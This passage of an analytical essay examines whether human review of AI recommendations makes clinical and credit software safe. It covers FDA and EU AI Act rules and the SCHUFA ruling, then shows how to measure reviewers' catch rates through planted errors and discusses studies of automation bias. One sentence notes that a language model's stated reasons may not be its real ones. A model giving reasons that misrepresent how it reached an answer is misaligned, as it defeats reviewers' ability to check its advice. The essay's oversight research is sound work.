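The two products in each pair settle the decision to about the same degree. They differ in how quickly the professional has to act or in the kind of data the software uses. Elsewhere in the guidance, a program that lists possible diagnoses in order of priority counts as a device because it uses an image, although it leaves the physician more choice than the program that names a single antibiotic.

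The FDA emphasizes time because it believes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, is worse in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider anything else. It concludes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The hospital's antibiotic system resembles the product in the left-hand column, but it advises on suspected blood infections, which can be emergencies. Its maker would have to persuade the agency that physicians have time to review the advice, and the five minutes in its statement of purpose might not be enough.

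When users have enough time, meeting the fourth criterion depends mostly on disclosure. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also point out missing or corrupted data. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. Its users have enough time and training, and it fails only because the maker does not adequately disclose which inputs the tool uses, how the training and test data differ, or which variables drove a recommendation.

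There are good arguments for this approach. Physicians have always used textbooks, guidelines and calculators that no regulator approved, and a program that matches a patient to a published guideline is similar. Device regulation is expensive and slow, and it could keep useful reminders and drug-interaction warnings from reaching physicians. The fourth criterion also gives makers a reason to build systems that physicians can question, much as MYCIN's developers wanted. Reading labels is also feasible for a federal agency, which cannot watch physicians in thousands of clinics.

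The test examines the review that the maker intends, and nobody has to measure how physicians actually review the recommendations. The software would have the same legal status at a hospital where physicians open the cited guideline for every patient as at one where they accept each recommendation within four seconds. The guidance says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion, but it sets no rate at which physicians must catch errors and calls for no figures from daily use.

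Disclosure can also fail to reveal the error that matters. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears only in a scanned letter, the coded allergy list is empty, just as it would be for a patient without allergies, so the software has no missing value to report. And when a language model's stated reasons are not its real ones, even a careful review of the stated reasons reveals little.

### The European test: what is the system for?

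By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act make a system's intended purpose the only test of whether it is high-risk, regardless of human involvement (paragraph 70). This applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The draft treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from the classification, so a provider cannot use it to avoid being classified as high-risk.

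Paragraph 71 allows one exception. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed purpose if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The kind of human involvement can help a provider show that a system does only this, but simply adding a human reviewer does not. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, and none of them applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or economic situation.

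The examples in the draft show where advice becomes too influential. A tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can count as preparatory because it does not evaluate the case, but one that produces a specific recommendation cannot, because the Commission regards that tool's role in the decision as decisive. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them based on an evaluation or labels some as less useful.

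Of the four exemptions, only the one for software that looks for deviations in past decisions depends on the quality of review. Such software may flag, for example, that an official's eligibility check departs from earlier practice. Before the flag can influence the original assessment, a person must carry out a "proper" review, which the Commission describes as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider both the flag and the evidence behind the original assessment.

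American and European regulators set different limits on how far software's advice can go. The FDA accepts ranked options from software that meets its other criteria but objects when the software names only one, whereas the Commission objects as soon as the software ranks or evaluates. The comparison is inexact because the two rules mostly cover different products. Medical software usually becomes high-risk through the EU's product rules, so it cannot use the exemptions in Article 6(3).

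The strongest reason to ignore the reviewer when classifying a system is that a reviewer is easy to add. If a human signature made a credit system low-risk, any lender could get that classification by employing somebody to sign. The provider also has to classify the system before anyone uses it, when there is no review to measure. A high-risk classification still allows the system to be used, but requires the provider to show that it is accurate and that people can oversee it, which an assessor would want to see anyway. For the listed uses, providers also have until December 2027 to prepare, instead of the original August 2026.

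The burden falls on organisations whose specialists really do review the advice, because their systems are subject to the same duties as systems whose users approve everything. Some providers may also remove useful advice to qualify for an exemption. A benefits office could then have a tool that lists the legal provisions but does not warn the official when a decision seems to contradict them.

### When a score is itself a decision

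In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked at what people do with advice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay. The woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency gave her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

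The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued in essence that its score was only advice and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already an automated decision. The law then forbids it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

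The judges were also concerned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection when two organisations split the work. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally could not explain the score because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This approach has the advantage of considering how much the advice actually influences the decision, which neither a label nor a statement of purpose can establish. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the conclusion depends on how banks in fact use the score. If banks regularly lent to people with low scores, the same score from the same software might not count as a decision. For the agency, this is also a weakness, because it does not control how banks use the score, and the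 court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

The rate at which people follow advice is a useful warning for an assessor but an incomplete measure of the advice's influence. Suppose loan officers refuse 96 of 100 applicants with a low score. They may be deferring to the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same view. To find out which, the bank can give the same 100 files to comparable officers without the score. If they refuse 93, the score has changed little. If they refuse 60, the score has probably turned about 36 approvals into refusals, and in those cases the second premise holds formally but not in practice. Whether the bank should worry about those 36 depends on how many of their scores were wrong.

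## The catch rate: how often a reviewer stops a wrong recommendation

The third premise of the argument from review is that specialists stop most wrong recommendations. A reviewer who is free to reject a recommendation may still accept a wrong one, so testing this premise requires measuring the catch rate. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and language models share, notes that guidance for clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether the oversight is working.

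The catch rate enters the risk directly:

harmful decisions from wrong advice = wrong recommendations × (1 − catch rate) × chance of harm.

In the antibiotic example, this came to one serious reaction per 10,000 recommendations.

An override counts as a catch only if the final decision is right. If the system recommends penicillin for an allergic patient and the physician switches to a drug that does not work against the infection, the physician has rejected wrong advice but still made a wrong decision. A study that counts every override of wrong advice as a catch can therefore overstate the catch rate.

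### Rejecting right advice

Reviewers also turn down good recommendations, which adds a second term to the risk:

harmful decisions after right advice = right recommendations × share that end in a wrong decision × chance of harm.

The share of right recommendations that reviewers replace with wrong ones can be small and still matter, because right recommendations usually far outnumber wrong ones. The hospital's system makes 9,900 right recommendations for every 100 wrong ones. If physicians replaced 2 per cent of the 9,900 with a wrong drug, they would make 198 wrong decisions, compared with the ten that result from missed errors. Training that makes physicians more suspicious of the system may raise both the catch rate and the share of right recommendations they wrongly replace.

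Neither overall accuracy nor the override rate separates the two kinds of error. Suppose three physicians each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and always make the correct choice when they override a wrong one.

| Physician | Wrong advice corrected (of 50) | Right advice replaced by a wrong choice (of 950) | Override rate | Final accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% |
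| B | 40 | 40 | 8% | 95% | 80% |
| C | 0 | 80 | 8% | 87% | 0% |

Physician A accepts every recommendation. Physician B stops most of the system's errors but introduces as many new errors as they stop, so A and B are equally accurate. Physician C overrides the system as often as B but never stops an error. A hospital could not distinguish A from B by accuracy alone, or B from C by override rate alone.

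Averages can mislead in real experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of trials in which participants relied on it appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

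Asking reviewers how much they trust the system can't replace counting how many wrong recommendations they stop. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall, so the balance between accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice varies considerably between groups of reviewers.

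### Measuring who changes their mind

Suppose a physician and the system both give the right diagnosis. The physician may have followed the advice or may have known the answer anyway, and the final decision looks the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then look only at cases where either the person or the system was right at the start, but not both, and calculate two shares:

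- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person adopted the advice. This is the adoption rate.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. This is the resistance rate.

In one experiment, people recruited online tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, with advice that was wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, they adopted right advice in 29.6 per cent of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.9 per cent. A perfect reviewer would score 100 per cent on both measures. Their main weakness was ignoring help they needed, which you could not tell from their 54 per cent accuracy with advice.

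*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, counts this approach as one of three main ones and notes that research on their validity across fields is limited. The more immediate problem for an assessor is that the resistance rate leaves out some of the wrong recommendations that a reviewer was supposed to stop. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the system are both wrong. This is sensible for studying reliance, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the advice.

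### What 46 physicians did with 92 wrong answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to CORA, a language model that answers from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all past residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

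The physicians made 736 decisions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent when they worked alone to 82.6 per cent with the system's advice, and only one physician did worse with it. The adoption rate was 64.3 per cent. The resistance rate was 64.6 per cent, so physicians seemed to stop nearly two-thirds of the system's errors.

The physicians stopped about half as many wrong recommendations. Chanda and colleagues do not report a catch rate, but their counts are enough to calculate it. Physicians working alone made 215 wrong decisions. CORA was right on 171 of these and wrong on the other 44. It was also wrong on 48 decisions that the physician had initially got right, so it gave wrong advice on 92 decisions in total.

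| Physician alone | CORA's advice | Decisions | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The zero also comes from subtraction. Physicians corrected 110 of their initial errors in total, all after right advice, which leaves none after wrong advice. The catch rate is therefore 31 out of 92, or 34 per cent.

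The general relation between the two figures is

catch rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *s*,

where *b* is the share of wrong recommendations on which the reviewer would have been right alone, *r* is the resistance rate, and *s* is the share of the remaining cases in which the reviewer still ends up right. Here *b* is 48 out of 92, or 0.52, *r* is 0.646 and *s* is zero. Even physicians who never gave in to wrong advice would have had a catch rate of only 52 per cent, because on the other questions they had no right answer to defend.

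The third premise is about what happens to wrong recommendations, and in this study two out of three became wrong decisions. A defender of CORA could fairly reply that 44 of those decisions don't show harm added by the system, since the physicians would have been wrong anyway. Wrong advice led the physicians to give up 17 right answers, while right advice led them to correct 110 wrong ones. But the 44 still count toward the third premise, because the physicians didn't stop those wrong recommendations.

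The table also shows that 67 of the physicians' 128 wrong final answers came after correct advice from CORA. In 61 of these cases, the physician was wrong at first and did not adopt CORA's answer. In the other six, the physician started with the correct answer and changed it, even though CORA had agreed with it.

Some systems don't let the reviewer give a first answer before seeing the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied an assistant that displays possible diagnoses while the physician is still talking to the patient. The assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but physicians saw them only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in about 56 per cent of consultations with the suggestion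 visible and 39 per cent with it hidden. With only 13 physicians, the difference could be due to chance. Still, the consultations with hidden suggestions show that physicians would often have made the same error as the assistant without seeing its suggestion.

### When the wrong answer has a citation

A single catch rate averages over cases that can differ greatly. In the CORA study, when physicians judged that none of the sources supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, a resistance rate of 92 per cent. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, the resistance rate was only 34.8 per cent (8 of 23 cases).

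The catch rates are even lower. The published counts imply that each group received 46 wrong recommendations, including those where the physician also started out wrong. Physicians ended up right in 23 of the 46 cases without apparent support (50 per cent) and in 8 of the 46 with it (17 per cent).

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most physician raters saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. Apparent support also helped physicians correct their own mistakes. The adoption rate was 76.9 per cent with apparent support and 34.0 per cent without it. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and apparent support is then misleading on the errors that most need catching.

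Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who were already convinced by it may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. The groups of 23 and 25 are also very small.

The study's 34 per cent also has limited application elsewhere for other reasons. The questions came from exam-style collections and each had one correct option. Physicians could not examine a patient, order a test or look anything up, any of which might help them catch errors in practice. On the other hand, they answered each question before seeing the advice and had to consider every source, which few physicians do on a busy ward. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an older open model. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but an assessor still would not know how many of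 the remaining errors physicians would stop.

The catch rate also depends on how the system presents its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis 25 to 31 per cent of the time when they saw the model's standard output, and 63 to 80 per cent of the time when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses with a wrong one at the top. A hospital therefore needs to measure its catch rate again after changing how the advice is presented.

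### Planting errors

In ordinary use, an assessor cannot easily find the wrong recommendations, since anyone who could reliably identify them would already have corrected them. They are also rare, and at an error rate of 1 per cent, the hospital would have to check about 10,000 recommendations to find 100 wrong ones. It is more practical to mix recommendations known to be wrong into ordinary ones, which is called seeding errors, and count how often the final decision is right. The test should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything might score well.

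Seeding is routine in airport security. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices them, and gives feedback. Screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

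But screeners may recognise a planted threat because the image looks fake. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 such images, they found that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for bags. A hit rate that includes obvious fakes probably overstates how often screeners would find real weapons.

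The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, takes more trouble to disguise its tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the process in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A separate quality division invents suspects and addresses, packs the samples as the police do, and sends them through the police property room. Of 973 test cases submitted from 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. Secrecy matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that researchers have also criticised declared tests for being too easy.

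The most realistic errors to plant in an advisory system's recommendations are ones it has made before. The antibiotic test should include a recommendation of penicillin for a patient whose allergy appears only in a scanned letter. A tenfold overdose is easier to invent, but reviewers are more likely to notice it.

The share of planted errors can also distort the result. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and they missed a smaller percentage when cancerous cells were more common. Reviewing recommendations is a different task, but if reviewers respond in the same way, a test in which half the recommendations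 are wrong will overstate the catch rate for a system that errs once in a hundred cases.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform that mixes images with known answers into the work and gives labellers feedback on them. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20 to 50 per cent reduced misses among the other images, where the share stayed at 20 per cent. Planting errors and giving feedback on them may therefore raise the catch rate as well as measure it. If so, the measured rate applies only while the hospital keeps planting errors.

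In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping", where reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, as an option for any organisation whose staff review AI decisions. It also asks organisations to log each override with its reasons and to document acceptable error rates. In a hospital, a planted error must never reach a patient, so the safest test uses invented patients. If the hospital plants errors in live work, the software has to cancel the order and reveal the error as soon as the physician signs.

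### Types, severity and numbers

The overall catch rate in a test with planted errors depends on the mix of errors the assessor plants. Suppose physicians stop 58 of 60 planted dosing errors and 12 of 40 planted missed allergies, an overall rate of 70 per cent. If nine out of ten of the system's real errors are missed allergies and the rest are dosing errors, physicians would stop only about 37 per cent of them (0.1 × 97 per cent + 0.9 × 30 per cent). The assessor should report a separate rate for each type of error and calculate the overall rate by weighting each one by how often the system makes that type of error in practice.

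The person who designs an error is a poor judge of its severity. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method for evaluating radiology reports, researchers inserted errors they intended to be clinically significant, but radiologists who did not know the plan graded 71 per cent of the invented findings as insignificant. Specialists also disagree with one another. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinical reviewers assessed 117 answers containing 13 types of planted error, and in 31 per cent of cases they disagreed about whether the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the clearer cases. At least two specialists should grade every planted error before the test, so that harmless errors can be left out of the count.

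The test also has to be large enough. Suppose physicians stop 45 of 50 planted errors, a rate *p* of 0.9 with *n* = 50. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the range is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or 79 to 96 per cent. Of the hospital's 100 wrong recommendations, physicians might therefore miss from 4 to 21, a fivefold difference in risk. If they stopped 180 of 200 instead, the range would be 85 to 93 per cent, or 7 to 15 missed per 100.

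The same formula gives a range of 25 to 44 per cent for the 31 catches out of 92 in the CORA study. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats every decision as independent, but each physician made 16 decisions and several physicians often answered the same question. A hospital should therefore spread its planted errors over many physicians and cases.

Splitting the errors by type makes each sample small again. If physicians stop all ten planted errors of one type, their true catch rate for that type could still, by the formula, be as low as 72 per cent. A test with 200 planted errors already takes 2,000 reviews, because it includes nine right recommendations for every error. The hospital will learn more about its risk if it draws most of the 200 errors from the few types that could kill a patient than if it divides them evenly among all types.

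## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A hospital that finds a low catch rate also needs to find out why its physicians accept wrong recommendations, because different causes call for different remedies. Suppose the antibiotic system recommends penicillin for a patient whose allergy appears only in a scanned letter, and the physician approves it. The physician may have skipped the letter because the system has been right all month, which is automation bias. Or a phone call may have interrupted the physician, who would have skipped the letter even without the system. A warning about over-reliance won't prevent this second kind of error, which is ordinary inattention.

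Anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their own estimate toward it, is easiest to notice in drug doses. A physician who would have correctly chosen 400 milligrams without a recommendation sees one for 800, rejects it, and settles on 600, which is still too much.

Sometimes reviewers would have made the wrong decision even without the advice. When physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, made a wrong decision after wrong advice, they had usually been wrong before they saw it. In those cases, being more suspicious of CORA would not have given them the knowledge they needed.

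### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term. A cockpit warning display gives pilots a shortcut because reading one message takes less effort than comparing a dozen instruments. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because the display shows a fire warning makes a commission error. A pilot who misses an overheating engine because the display stays dark makes an omission error. In both cases, people treat the automation as infallible and stop looking for information themselves, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which follows a 2010 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

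Researchers can separate automation bias from the other causes by giving the same person the same cases with and without advice. Someone who misses a problem both times was inattentive or lacked the knowledge. Someone who answers correctly without advice but incorrectly after wrong advice most clearly shows automation bias. A partial shift towards the advice indicates anchoring, which some researchers regard as one facet of automation bias. Many experiments omit the round without advice, which makes their results harder to interpret.

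### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

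| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong suggestions that each group caught. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many as inexperienced ones, but fewer than half of the total. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only with correct suggestions would not have seen the difference.

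Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 may have been hard cases that many readers would have misjudged anyway. Their difficulty probably doesn't explain a fall from about 80 to 20 per cent, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again with AI six weeks later. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI failed to mark. The readers found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. When the software marked nothing, they overlooked or dismissed many cancers that they were able to see.

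The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This drop of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain so many missed cancers, so readers may often have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless. But the average covers the whole image, and they may have looked much less at the cancer itself. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the flags are right, but a cancer the AI doesn't flag gets less attention.

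False alarms had the opposite effect in the British study. On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it. The flags carried scores, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. A hospital that tested these readers only with planted false alarms would have concluded that they were hard to mislead.

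In a small study of brain scans, experience seems to have protected readers from the AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers gave a verdict of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that verdict in 19 of 30 both times. If junior physicians cover the nights, a hospital needs to know how often they catch the AI's errors, as well as how often consultants do.

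### Estimates under a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues studied anchoring and time pressure together. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. These estimates matter because one common method of sequencing a tumour's DNA needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. When analysing automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold.

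In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts who had been right on their own became wrong after the AI gave them wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. The rate is low partly because they divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among the cases that count towards the resistance rate, where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

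Correct advice moved experts from the wrong side to the right side only 29 times. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the average estimate closer to the truth. Without a countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the 38 switches to the wrong side might have happened without the AI, because an expert can put the same image at 27 per cent one day and 24 per cent two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study did not measure how often this happened.

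To measure anchoring, researchers often treat the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice.

If a pathologist first says 20 per cent, the AI says 40 and the pathologist settles on 30, *w* is 0.5. A statistical model based on this idea gave the experts' own estimates a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. Experts crossed to the wrong side 19 times in each condition, but when they did, they ended up an average of 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

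A weight near one half is reasonable when two estimates are independent and equally good, because averaging them partly cancels their errors. The experts gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates, but those estimates still made the experts' final estimates less accurate.

### When rejecting takes more work

Software can also discourage corrections by making them laborious. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. They checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

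Participants who had to type the correct figure when they rejected one accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. If a hospital's software lets physicians accept a recommendation with one click but requires a new order and a written reason to reject it, they will probably accept more wrong recommendations, and a check of overall accuracy may not reveal this.

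Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier overlooked more errors, although only 1,230 had answered the survey. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The type of error mattered a lot. Participants correctly handled 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31 per cent of figures that broke the definitions they had been given. Someone who doesn't fully understand a definition will find it hard to see that a figure breaks it.

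Beck and colleagues did not require participants to be specialists, so their figures may not apply to physicians in a hospital. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in the other studies came from participants with little reason to check the advice. But Dratsch's radiologists and Taib's readers were also specialists working in their own field, and wrong advice still misled them badly.

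A hospital therefore cannot safely assume the third premise of the argument from review, that specialists stop most wrong recommendations. The premise may hold for a particular group of reviewers and a particular kind of error, but the hospital has to measure whether it does.

### Training

The most common proposal is to teach reviewers about the system's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had inserted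 errors for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases. Those whose advice contained inserted errors scored 73.3 per cent, and their first choice was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, they were right about 62 per cent of the time on the three cases with errors, since the average of 62 and 90.5 is about 76.

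Trained physicians are still vulnerable to wrong advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Nobody worked without AI either, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from being misled by bad advice. The trial also did not measure whether the training made physicians reject correct recommendations, which is a real possibility when a course spends hours on a model's mistakes.

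### Explanations

An explanation could help the reviewer find the flaw in a wrong recommendation, or make the recommendation more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. The study measured how often their diagnosis matched the model's, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Most of the figures are ranges because the rate depended on whether the text accompanying the model's diagnosis was itself correct.

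| Output the radiologist saw | Matched a wrong diagnosis | Matched a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. This is true in comparison with the ranked list, but radiologists accepted wrong advice no more often when they saw a bare diagnosis than when they saw the reasoning. The advantage over the bare diagnosis came mainly from radiologists accepting more correct advice and the model giving more of it. The model was right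 in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent otherwise.

The ranked list did worst on both measures, although physicians are used to thinking in lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easy it is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. A physician can compare a recommended dose with the cited line of a dosing table in seconds. If the system instead writes that the clinical picture is most consistent with pneumonia, the physician has to repeat most of the diagnosis to check it.

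### Confidence signals

A system could also show reviewers which recommendations to doubt. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

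This is the most encouraging result among the remedies because the signal directs physicians' attention to particular cases rather than encouraging suspicion of every recommendation. But the published summary gives one score for all six cases. A hospital would need separate figures for the three right and three wrong recommendations to know whether physicians also became less willing to accept good advice. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so either may have produced the benefit.

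The lights are a second source of advice, and they can be wrong too. The researchers inserted the mistakes deliberately, and three other models may detect such mistakes more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself, since they might make those too. A green light on a wrong recommendation could leave the physician worse off than no light. A hospital that wants to use such lights should test them on errors that the AI making the recommendations has actually made.

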